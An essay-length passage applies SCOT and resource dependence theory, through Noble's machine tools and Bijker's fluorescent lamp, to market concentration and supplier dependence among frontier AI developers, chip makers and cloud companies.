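*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Carroll Pursell predicted it would become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, attacked it in *Science* as dogmatic and pointed to a gap between military and corporate aims. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained of "inattention to basic chronology" and of Noble's preference for social and political explanations over economic ones.

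Brody's point about the gap matters here. If the Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts and General Electric's managers wanted control over machinists, two groups with different aims supported the same design, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Air Force's orders are well documented, but the evidence about managers' motives is weaker because much of it comes from engineers looking back some thirty years later. The engineers agree with one another, though, and some had no obvious reason to describe their employer this way.

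Smith's complaint about economics is harder to settle. Noble made his own economic argument in an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), citing a study of metalworking in which direct labour made up about 10 per cent of production costs but received 80 per cent of the engineering effort to reduce those costs. He thought cost alone could not explain the imbalance. But nobody developed record-playback machine tools far enough to compare their costs with those of numerical control over several years. Noble admits that his account of what workers might have gained from record-playback is speculation. The best indication that the method was sound is that it was the main way of programming industrial robots for decades.

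Another dispute concerns the effects of numerical control outside the aircraft industry. B. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking software company in Michigan, wrote in The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that small workshops had adopted it because it suited batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts, too few to justify a special machine and too many to make by hand. He had never seen a workshop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought machinists gained skill because they now planned the cutting as well as doing it.

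Kuttner claimed that about 90 per cent of the machines were in small workshops. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book for the magazine, replied with a 1983 industry survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and 60 per cent of the numerically controlled ones. This contradicts Kuttner's figure, but it also means that smaller plants had by then acquired the technology in proportion to their share of all machine tools. Fallows called the book a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated", and found the claim that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers much less persuasive than the history.

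Both may be right about different periods. The Air Force's money strongly influenced which design got built, but it did not permanently determine who would program it. Thirty years later, with cheaper equipment, a machinist in a ten-person workshop could write the program himself. Workers in large aircraft plants had less chance to do so because those plants, as Kuttner acknowledged, had separated programming from cutting.

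### The cost of building a frontier model

Frontier AI models cost far more than an experimental machine tool. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that hardware and energy costs for the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They estimated that, at cloud rental prices, training OpenAI's GPT-4 would have cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million, both from 2023. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Research staff accounted for between 29 and 49 per cent of the development costs of the models they examined closely.

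Data centres and their chips cost much more than any single training run, and companies also use them to serve customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres, and told investors to expect higher spending in 2026.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are approximate because the data cover only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The largest system in March 2025 belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 chips, with hardware that cost about $7 billion.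 The French machine that BigScience used had almost 2,700 graphics processors, of an older and slower type.

The companies' share of important models has grown along with their share of the equipment. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* reports that until 2014 most significant machine learning models came from universities. Its 2025 edition reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. University researchers still publish much of the basic research, but someone with an unusual idea for a model usually cannot test it at the largest scale without a company's help.

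Frontier developers have other resources as well. Google can put a model into its search engine, and Microsoft can put one into its office software, so that people meet it in products they already use. These are the links to existing technologies that Klein and Kleinman describe, and a new company has to pay for advertising to make up for not having them. (Companies' spending on political influence is another such resource.)

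The people who provide material for the models are at the other extreme. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes how companies obtain data through billions of small exchanges in which a person gets a service and gives up information. Each exchange seems too minor to argue about. Journalists and researchers are more aware of what they contribute, but they have trouble charging for it, because copying information costs almost nothing and competition drives its price towards the cost of a copy. Most of the value then goes to whoever can collect and process the information on a large scale.

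Vincent and colleagues propose that the dispersed contributors bargain collectively, through organisations representing large numbers of writers, scientists or ordinary users. These organisations would negotiate both payment and what companies may build with the data. This goes further than Williams and Edge's veto, since the contributors would have influence before the product existed. One obstacle is competition law, under which an agreement among sellers about terms can count as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to clarify which joint ventures are legal. Their paper gives no evidence that such bargaining would work, and a company that can train on similar material from elsewhere has little reason to agree to terms.

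### How many firms there are

To say how concentrated an industry is, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They express each firm's market share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. Squaring gives more weight to the large firms, so the firm with 40 per cent accounts for more than half of the total. A market with only one firm has an index of 1.

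The inverse of the index, 1/H, is easier to interpret. If n firms have equal shares, H is n × (1/n)², or 1/n, so the inverse is the number of firms. If the shares are unequal, the inverse is the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated, which is about 3.3 for the four firms in the example. Since 2023, American competition authorities have called a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800 on their scale of up to 10,000, or 0.18 in the form used here.

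The result for AI depends on which part of the industry one measures. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That share alone gives an index of at least 0.36, however small the other designers are.

Most developers do not need to own chips, because they can rent computing from cloud providers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon at 30 per cent of the cloud market in mid-2025, Microsoft at 20 per cent and Google at 13 per cent, with no other provider above about 4 per cent. These three contribute 0.147 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, and the other providers can add at most about 0.015 because their individual shares are so small.

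Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of American businesses' spending on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, is therefore between 0.277 and 0.291, depending on how the other 12 per cent is divided. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it may have overstated Anthropic's share.

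| What the shares measure | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power, by chip designer | at least 0.36 | fewer than 2.8 |
| Business spending on language models | 0.28 to 0.29 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Cloud computing of all kinds | 0.15 to 0.16 | 6.2 to 6.8 |

So the same industry appears to have fewer than three firms, or more than six, depending on the layer. The cloud figure probably understates the concentration in AI, since it includes ordinary storage and databases. The figure for language models would also change for other groups of customers. OpenAI, through ChatGPT, has a much larger lead among the general public than among businesses, and Chinese customers buy mainly from Chinese companies.

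The index also treats the firms as independent. Google appears in all three layers because it designs chips, provides cloud computing and develops models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computing to companies whose models compete with their own. An organisation that wants to avoid Google entirely has fewer choices than any one row suggests.

### Whether one firm will end up with the market

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. Water supply is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would be a waste. AI has some of the same features. Suppose training a model costs F and each use costs c. One firm serving q uses spends F + cq, while n firms sharing the same customers spend nF + cq in total. The extra firms add (n − 1)F to the cost without increasing output.

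In practice, the size of the fixed cost F relative to the market is what matters. With invented numbers, if a model costs $1 billion to train and customers spend $5 billion a year, having five firms instead of one adds $4 billion in costs, and most of them would probably fail. If customers spend $100 billion, the extra $4 billion is only 4 per cent of spending, and competition is affordable. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue against the monopoly view in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly* (2025).

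There is good evidence on their side. GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, but since then first place in public tests has moved repeatedly among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Sales have also shifted, at least among businesses. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. A firm with a natural monopoly would not normally lose almost half its share in two years.

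Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, have stayed close behind the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about a year behind in late 2024 and about four months behind in May 2026. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Mistral AI develops them in France. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in 2024, cost about $5.6 million in computing. That figure excludes salaries, equipment and earlier experiments, so it isn't comparable with a full development budget, but it suggests that a follower can catch up for less than the leader spent.

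Vincent and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion from the economics of information. They argue that those who already have capital gain most from new information, and that any two of them can gain more by combining. They see no natural limit to this process, and call its extreme form, in which one or a few actors are in control, a "capital singularity". They offer no market data for this prediction. They also mention that AI developers train on the output of their competitors' leading models. This weakens the prediction, because the ease of copying that hurts journalists also makes it hard for a leading developer to keep its advantage.

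They raise better objections to relying on open models. One is that the most capable models may keep or increase their lead. If Epoch's estimate is right, this has not happened yet, although a four-month lead may matter more in some uses than in others. Another is that capital may still decide who can use or profit from an open model. Anybody may download one, but serving it to millions of people takes data centres, which the firms in the cloud market mostly own. The developers of open models also have large resources. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and a hedge fund backed DeepSeek.

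An older argument in economics also makes it uncertain whether the market will stay divided. In the calculation above, F stays the same as the market grows. John Sutton, an economist who studied industries with heavy spending on advertising and research, pointed out that firms in such industries choose F themselves. If a better product attracts customers, a larger market gives each firm a reason to spend more, so the cost of taking part rises with the market and the number of leading firms may remain small. Training costs that more than double every year fit this pattern. An industry can have three or four leading firms for decades, with fierce competition among them and very few newcomers.

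### Several firms can offer one design

The number of firms in a market does not show how many kinds of product they sell. In the Air Force's order for 105 machine tools, General Electric and a partner supplied the controls for 55, and three other suppliers shared the remaining 50. The concentration index for the suppliers is at least 0.35, equivalent to fewer than three equal firms, which is more concentrated than business spending on language models. The suppliers' systems differed a good deal in their electronics, but all 105 machines used numerical control, so an index of programming methods would be 1. None of the machines would have suited a machinist who preferred to record his own movements.

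The leading AI companies also offer similar products. Nearly all train a large neural network to predict text, train it further to follow instructions as a helpful assistant, and sell access to it by subscription or by the amount of text it processes. Competition among them has affected price, speed and quality more than this basic form, partly because their engineers share many assumptions about what a good model is.

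Whether open-weight models count as a different design depends on who is choosing. A student who wants help with an essay may see no difference. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may accept only a model it can run on its own computers. Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models made up 11 per cent of businesses' use of language models in 2025. Applying the index to the two kinds of model instead of to firms, with shares of 89 and 11 per cent, gives 0.80, the equivalent of 1.2 equal kinds. The short lag means that good open models are available, but the businesses surveyed still mostly used closed ones. They may find a hosted service more convenient, so the low share doesn't prove that anybody prevented them from choosing.

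Open-weight models allow more people to take part in design. An organisation can train a published model further on its own documents at a tiny fraction of the original cost, so users can do more than accept or reject a model. Many thousands of modified versions are in circulation. But the original developer has already chosen the model's size, languages and training text, and further training can only partly change these choices. A community whose language hardly appears in the original data can improve how well the model handles it, but starting again with different data would require a supercomputer like the one BigScience borrowed.

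## How dependence settles a dispute over design

BigScience's working groups did several steps at once to fit the French supercomputer's schedule, and nobody had to convince them that this was a good way to work. Disputes over a product's design can also end without persuasion when one side needs something the other controls.

Both closure mechanisms that Pinch and Bijker described work by changing people's minds about whether a bicycle is safe or what a tyre is for. Mikael Hård, a historian of technology, objected to this emphasis on agreement in *Beyond Harmony and Consensus* (1993) and proposed that researchers start from conflict. As Klein and Kleinman summarize his view, societies are built around inequalities of power, whose basis lies above the level of dealings between particular groups. A researcher who starts from conflict does not assume that everybody was satisfied when an argument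 stopped. The losing side may have changed its mind, but it may also have run out of money or decided that offending the winner was too risky.

A researcher who expects to find a loser risks finding one everywhere. To show that power settled a dispute, the researcher has to say what one group could do to the other. Klein and Kleinman take such an explanation from the study of organisations.

### What makes a resource critical

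Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, explained what organisations do by what they need from others. Their theory, resource dependence, builds on an account of power that the sociologist Richard Emerson published in 1962. For Emerson, A depends on B more if A cares a lot about something B can provide, and less if A can easily get it elsewhere. B's power over A is simply A's dependence on B. Since B usually needs something from A as well, what matters in a dispute is the difference:

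B's advantage over A = A's dependence on B − B's dependence on A

Two organisations can have a great deal of power over each other while neither has much of an advantage. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in large numbers from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of what it made to General Motors.

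According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik thought one organisation's dependence on another was determined by how important the resource is, how freely its owner can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Importance depends partly on the resource's share of an organisation's purchases, which for steel is larger at a carmaker than at a computer maker. But Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource can also be critical, meaning that the organisation could not keep going without it, even if it costs very little. An office spends a small part of its budget on electricity but would have to close without it. The electricity company still cannot dictate terms, because it is not free to refuse a paying customer.

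The owner of a resource can dictate terms when the other side needs it and cannot get it elsewhere, and when the owner is free to refuse and would lose little by refusing. The dependent organisation can give in, look for other suppliers, pretend to have complied, or buy the organisation it depends on. It can also join forces with others in the same position, so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. Nienhüser notes that giving in tends to invite further demands, because other organisations take the first success as a sign that they will succeed too. He thinks the evidence supports Pfeffer and Salancik's theory well on the whole, but finds that they never worked out when an organisation will comply and when it will resist. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining past settlements than for predicting new ones.

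### A lamp that used too little electricity

Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, a chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), begins with an arrangement that benefited both the lamp makers and the utilities, the local electricity companies. General Electric controlled about 90 per cent of the American market for ordinary filament bulbs through its patent licences, and Westinghouse was its main licensee. Both relied on the utilities to sell and advertise their bulbs. In the 1930s many utilities replaced customers' bulbs for free with brighter ones, which the lamp makers supplied cheaply, and customers then used more electricity.

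In April 1938 the two lamp makers began selling fluorescent lamps as a source of coloured light. They were in a hurry because the designers of the 1939 New York World's Fair wanted coloured lighting and would otherwise have used high-voltage tubes from other companies. The utilities saw the lamp as an expensive novelty for theatres and shop displays and did not object.

Within six months the lamp makers were advertising a white version for ordinary rooms and promising many times more light for the same wattage. The utilities now saw a machine for using less electricity. In Bijker's terms, there were two artefacts, a tint lamp and a high-efficiency daylight lamp, although the glass tubes were much the same. Staff at Westinghouse worked out in 1939 who would receive each dollar that a customer spent on lighting:

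| Recipient | Filament lighting | Fluorescent lighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 80 cents | 44 cents |
| Contractor | 10 cents | 12 cents |
| Equipment suppliers | 6 cents | 20 cents |
| Lamp makers | 4 cents | 24 cents |

Almost any other assumptions would have made the difference larger. The utilities responded by telling customers that the most impressive claims were true only of green or blue light, and people then accused them of protecting their own sales. The lamp makers were worried too, because replacements made up 93 per cent of their business and nobody knew how long the new tubes would last. Ward Harrison of General Electric feared that "our first sale will be almost our last sale".

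The two sides met on 24 and 25 April 1939 at Nela Park, General Electric's lamp headquarters in Cleveland. They agreed not to promote fluorescent lamps for general lighting until equipment could provide 50 to 100 footcandles. A footcandle is the light a standard candle casts on a surface one foot away, and filament lighting at the time probably averaged about 15. No fluorescent installation came near the agreed level. Bijker claims that the people in the room invented a third artefact, the high-intensity daylight lamp, at the conference table. At 50 to 100 footcandles, even an efficient lamp would use enough electricity to protect the utilities' income.

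A week later General Electric adopted a policy that its lamps "should not be presented as a light source which will reduce lighting costs". Westinghouse promised to oppose using the lamps to reduce wattage. The utilities' testing laboratory had already produced a justification, two days after the meeting. It suggested that human eyes had evolved in bright daylight, so people would probably not be content with dim light of a daylight colour. The utilities also devised a standard cost comparison that counted equipment and replacement tubes as well as electricity, and the lamp makers accepted it without enthusiasm. General Electric then developed higher-wattage lamps, finally producing the high-intensity lamp.

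Bijker took most of this from letters and minutes that a Senate committee published in 1942 while investigating whether the companies had broken competition law. He acknowledges that the government attorney who presented them was biased. But the documents date from the time of the dispute, so they are better evidence of motives than the recollections Noble collected thirty years later.

### Why the lamp makers gave way

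Bijker explains the settlement through the technological frames of the two groups. The utilities thought of themselves as teachers of the public, so they treated the dispute as a matter of what to tell customers and imposed technical standards only later. Each group then adjusted its frame to the new lamp. This explains the form of the settlement well, but it is weaker at explaining why the lamp makers agreed to it, when they had a product that customers wanted and stood to receive six times as large a share of each dollar.

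Klein and Kleinman explain why the lamp makers gave in by pointing to a remark that Bijker quotes without making much of it. John Mueller, who chaired the utilities' lighting sales committee, thought it was partly because the lamp makers knew they "really couldn't put across any lighting promotion without the help of the utilities". Klein and Kleinman argue that such dependence deserves attention in its own right, because a stronger organisation can make a weaker one accept a design that does not work for it.

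The conditions for dependence were largely present. The utilities were an important sales channel, and they could choose which lamps to recommend. More than a hundred of them belonged to the same association and set policy through its committees, so General Electric could not easily turn to another utility if one refused. The utilities also tried to stay united. Howard Sharp, another member of Mueller's committee, suggested sending the membership a brief outline of the Nela Park meeting instead of the full minutes, partly to make it harder for anybody to divide them.

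Dependence also helps to explain why one lamp maker, Hygrade Sylvania, behaved differently. It had only about 5.5 per cent of the market for filament bulbs, so it had less to lose if the utilities turned against it, and it had fluorescent patents of its own. It sold high-efficiency lamps aggressively and soon had 20 per cent of the fluorescent market. Its success strained the agreement. In a catalogue, General Electric's supply company listed prices for fixtures without the shields called for at the Nela Park meeting, and warned buyers that shields would reduce the light by 30 per cent. When Harrison complained, the supply company blamed competition from Sylvania.

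Consumers had no representative at Nela Park, and the companies did not publicise their new policies widely. An office manager could still buy or refuse a fluorescent lamp, but would not have known that its makers had agreed to stop promoting it as a way to save money. As a measure of the result, Bijker notes that from 1974 offices could remove up to half of their fluorescent tubes without making conditions any worse for the clerks. Consumers did get a lamp that produced more light per watt than a filament bulb, and Sylvania's salesmen readily told them so, but many paid for far more light than they needed.

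Klein and Kleinman's rereading has limits. The lamp makers had needed the utilities for years but still advertised efficiency in 1938, and they gave way only after the utilities had organised and confronted them. Mueller was also describing a victory for his own side. Harrison had his own reason to want brighter rooms, since he told the utilities that General Electric could expect enough replacement sales only if people at least doubled their lighting. A month after the meeting, Mueller was urging his committee to make concessions in return, because he feared that the lamp makers might campaign without the utilities and win customers over. Bijker calls the outcome a compromise, which fits the evidence better than one side giving orders, although the customers who paid the electricity bills had no means of bargaining.

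### Chips and cloud computing

Frontier developers depend on a chain of suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make chips that Nvidia designs. Cloud companies fill data centres with the chips, and developers rent the computing to train and run their models.

Nvidia's customers include some of the richest companies in the world, but money alone does not get them chips first. In 2024 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive to dinner and begged him for more chips. Buyers can turn to other designers, but much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt that software before it will run well on other chips.

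This kind of dependence can influence the design of the models themselves. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. One of her examples is capsule networks, an alternative way of recognising images that ran slowly on standard AI chips. Researchers were free to pursue the idea, but each experiment took longer, which gave them a reason to choose something else. It is hard to say how good capsule networks would have become, for the same reason that it is hard to judge record-playback machine tools.

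Cloud companies have also become shareholders of the developers that rent from them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain documents from all five companies. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to part of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, exercise control or be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The developers got discounted computing, and the cloud companies got access to the developers' technology and confidential business information.

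The FTC staff warned that these terms could make it more expensive for a developer to switch suppliers and harder for other companies to obtain computing and skilled engineers. The staff presented these as possibilities to watch and did not claim that any had happened. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman a few days later, dissented from the part of the study that discussed them.

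The terms still show how an investor can gain influence over a developer without owning a majority of its shares. Like the utilities with their free bulbs, a cloud company provides something on generous terms and leads the other side to build its business around it. The study contains much less about whether cloud companies have used this position to change what a model does. Effects on where a model runs and on whose chips are better documented. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner. It also said that its engineers were working with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, so the developer was influencing its supplier's design as well.

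### When a supplier withdraws its model

Some companies further along the chain build products on other companies' models. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced plans to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The choice of models was part of Cursor's design, and OpenAI could remove its own models from that choice without asking Cursor or its users.

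In a similar case in June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some capacity through other providers and offered its users a discount on a Google model. The sale to OpenAI then fell through, and Cognition, a smaller AI company, bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

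In both cases the supplier acted because of who owned the customer or was about to own it. Windsurf's engineers had made no product change that Anthropic objected to, and persuading Anthropic that the product was good would not have helped. Anthropic restored access when the owner changed. This kind of dependence is easy to miss while relations are good, and a study based on interviews with Windsurf's designers in early 2025 might not have mentioned it.

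Cursor's position is stronger than Windsurf's was. It has eleven weeks to prepare, its parent company has its own model, and it can buy models from other developers. It has also been training its own models, and in March 2026 it acknowledged that it had built one of them, Composer 2, on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI will lose the sales it made through Cursor, but it sells its own coding product to the same programmers, so it loses less by refusing to supply Cursor than a supplier with no other way to reach them would.

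### Buying the organisation one depends on

Davis and Cobb rank the responses to dependence by how much they constrain an organisation. Keeping several suppliers constrains it very little, alliances and seats on each other's boards constrain it more, and a merger constrains it most. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that companies often merge to control an exchange they cannot do without, whereas economists usually explain mergers by the savings they bring.

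The Next Web reported that on 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing and downloading open-weight models, along with free software for using them. Resource dependence suggests that one motive was to rely less on the large cloud companies, which accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2025 and are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. People who download models can run them on their own computers, so Hugging Face gives Nvidia a way to reach customers outside the large clouds.

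This is an inference, and the theory's record on mergers is not strong enough to confirm it. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries, and that what is true of groups need not be true of their members. In the 2008 American presidential election, more than 90 per cent of Black voters supported Barack Obama, yet five of the six states with the largest shares of Black residents voted for his opponent. Similarly, mergers may be more common between industries that trade heavily with each other even if no company merged to escape dependence.

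The purchase matters for design because Hugging Face's software also helps models run on chips from Nvidia's competitors. When Hugging Face raised $235 million in 2023, its investors included Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel, and all had an interest in fair treatment for their chips. A single owner could keep every model free to download and still assign fewer engineers to support other companies' chips. Nobody has shown that Nvidia plans to do this. A test would be to compare how soon new models run well on different chips before and after the sale.

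Hugging Face is convenient but not critical in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense. Anybody who has a copy of an open-weight model can put it on another site, and Alibaba runs a large hosting site in China. If Hugging Face closed, companies that had downloaded their models could keep using them, but a developer that lost its supply of computing could not continue for long.

### Several suppliers, and dependence in reverse

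Many businesses protect themselves by buying from more than one developer. In a 2025 survey of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 37 per cent were using five or more models. Switching completely is less common. Menlo Ventures found in the same year that only 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous twelve months, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Those that stayed may have been satisfied, or may have found that instructions and tests written for one model worked badly with another. A second supplier gives a business some protection against a sudden refusal, but little against terms that all the suppliers share.

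Open-weight models give more protection, because a developer cannot withdraw a file that others have already copied. But it can still stop publishing new ones. A company that has built its product on one generation of open models may then have to choose between falling behind and paying for a closed model. At present, enough developers publish open models, and they follow the leaders closely enough, that the damage would be limited if one of them stopped.

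Developers have loosened their ties to individual cloud companies as well. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it settled for the right to make the first offer on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and the next month it committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, while Amazon remained its main training partner. These developers still depend on cloud companies as a group, and their contracts commit them to years of large payments. But no single cloud company can now stop their work by refusing to supply them. The lamp makers were weakest on this point because the utilities refused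 together.

With contracts this large, the supplier can become the more dependent side. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion of future business contracted by its commercial customers. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would need other customers for its data centres. The same thing happens between developers and the companies that build on their models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in August 2025 that two customers, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Unlike an individual subscriber, a customer of that size can bargain over price and capacity, and perhaps over what the next model should be good at.

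Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI in the way Davis and Cobb would recommend, by finding another supplier. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot, the assistant in its office software, which until then had relied mainly on OpenAI's models. At first Anthropic ran its models on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft was paying for a service hosted by its largest cloud competitor.

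## Shared assumptions as a form of power, and the constructivists' reply

Microsoft could add Anthropic's models to Copilot alongside OpenAI's because the two companies sell much the same thing, a large language model that answers written requests. Neither company forced this design on the other. When engineers at rival firms agree on what a good product looks like, they leave some alternatives out of consideration without anyone having to cut off a supplier or outspend an opponent. Bijker based his reply to the structural critics on this kind of limit on what engineers consider.

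### What a technological frame does

Early SCOT studies were good at showing that a design could have turned out differently, but less good at explaining why so much stays the same. Bijker admitted in 1990 that the engineers in these accounts seemed to have no history and no limits on what they could do. The technological frame was meant to supply those limits. It includes shared goals, methods and model examples, as well as theories, test procedures, cultural values, and skills that people cannot put into words.

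A frame forms as the members of a group work on a technology together, and it lasts only while they keep interacting. It narrows the possibilities they consider, but makes the remaining ones clearer and easier to act on. Chemists in the celluloid industry, for example, had a settled idea of which problems were worth solving and how to solve them.

People belong to a frame to different degrees, which Bijker calls their inclusion. As Prell explains, people with high inclusion think and act largely in the frame's terms, while those with low inclusion are less affected by it and may belong to other frames as well. Leo Baekeland, the inventor of Bakelite, had made his money from photographic paper and had low inclusion in the celluloid chemists' frame. Bijker uses this to help explain why Baekeland succeeded with a chemical reaction that others had tried and abandoned.

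Bijker expects the kind of innovation to depend on how many frames matter. When no group dominates, as in the early years of the bicycle, people try many designs, some of them radical, and each design has to win supporters. When one group dominates, it decides what counts as a problem and a solution. Its innovations are mostly conventional, and people judge them by how well they correct some failure in the existing product. When two established groups have different frames, arguments that convince one do little to persuade the other. The groups may then appeal to outsiders, or look for a design that suits both, as the lamp makers and the utilities did.

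Bijker expects many designs in the open situation "if the necessary resources are available to a range of actors", but he does not discuss this condition further. The critics want to know how resources come to be available to some people and not to others, and the frame concept does not help answer that.

### Power without orders

In *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), Bijker follows the sociologist Anthony Giddens in treating power as a relation rather than a possession. One person has power over another to the extent that she can get results that depend on what the other does. Some power exists in every relationship.

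Bijker holds that much power consists in fixed meanings, and he calls this semiotic power. As a group's frame gets stronger, its members find it harder to see the artefact in any other way. He calls the everyday moves by which people fix meanings "micropolitics". Prell lists some of them, such as recruiting supporters by presenting a design as the answer to their problem, criticising a design from another group's point of view, and making allies of key people. Products then help to hold these relations in place. *Wiebe Bijker's Bicycles, Bakelites and Bulbs* (2013), a post on a blog about bicycle research, quotes his description of artefacts as "solidifying power relations".

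A settled product limits people without anyone giving them orders, and how it limits them depends on their inclusion. An engineer at a car company can think of hundreds of changes to an engine, but may find it hard to imagine a town laid out without cars. Somebody who knows nothing about engines can't suggest such changes and can only take the car or leave it.

This answers part of the criticism. Winner asked why some decisions never reach the agenda, and a strong frame is one possible reason, since nobody needs to suppress an option that nobody thinks of. But a strong frame does not explain why one group's meanings become fixed rather than another's. If the successful group recruited more allies, we still need to know what it could offer them.

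### Two attempts to add the social context

Two studies from the 1990s fairly test Pinch's claim that SCOT's neglect of power was not an inherent limitation, because the researchers kept SCOT's concepts and added some of the missing context.

Kline and Pinch's study of rural car owners follows users after the car's design had apparently settled. Farmers jacked up the car and ran a belt from a rear wheel to drive machines such as corn shellers and washing machines, and other firms sold kits for this. Interpretive flexibility had returned, because users now saw the car as a source of power for the farm. Tractors and rural electricity later made these conversions unnecessary. Gender roles, a social structure that existed before the car, kept women out of this work and influenced the design. Adapting the car then reinforced those roles by confirming men's reputation for being good with machines.

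Rosen's 1993 study of mountain bikes gives an economic structure the same role. In the 1970s, Californian riders adapted heavy old bicycles for riding down mountain tracks, and some began building frames in home workshops. Larger firms then took up the idea, but the design did not settle as the safety bicycle's had. Rosen explains this continual redesign and lack of closure partly by the flexible production systems that emerged in the mid-1970s, which let manufacturers change their models often. He also gives advertising a part in "pushing stabilization in a particular direction".

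Both studies support Pinch, since the researchers could discuss structure without abandoning SCOT. But one study brought in gender and the other the organisation of production, and SCOT's own rules required neither. A researcher who did not think of gender could have followed the same method and missed it. Klein and Kleinman call these efforts piecemeal and ask for a more comprehensive set of concepts.

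### Why the critics were not satisfied

Klein and Kleinman object that Bijker's theory of power is too vague and comes too late in his 1995 book, after he has told the stories of the bicycle, Bakelite and the lamp without it. Earlier in the book he mentions the rhetorical power of speed without saying what makes rhetoric powerful, and economic power without defining it. He also gives a section to lawsuits over electric lamp patents but doesn't explain how a patent strengthens its owner. Only some companies can afford to defend a patent in court, and that may affect which lamp reaches the market.

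They also object that he treats frames as if each new technology produced its own. Klein and Kleinman think a group builds its frame largely from ideas that are already widespread. Women of the 1870s did not have to tell bicycle manufacturers that they wanted to ride in a respectable posture, because the manufacturers had grown up with the same rules of propriety. Some of these inherited ideas are so familiar that people no longer notice them. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American analysts recognised Soviet units in aerial photographs by the trapezoidal layout of their missile sites. The units had followed their technical manuals, so the layout came largely from a routine that earlier officers had written down.

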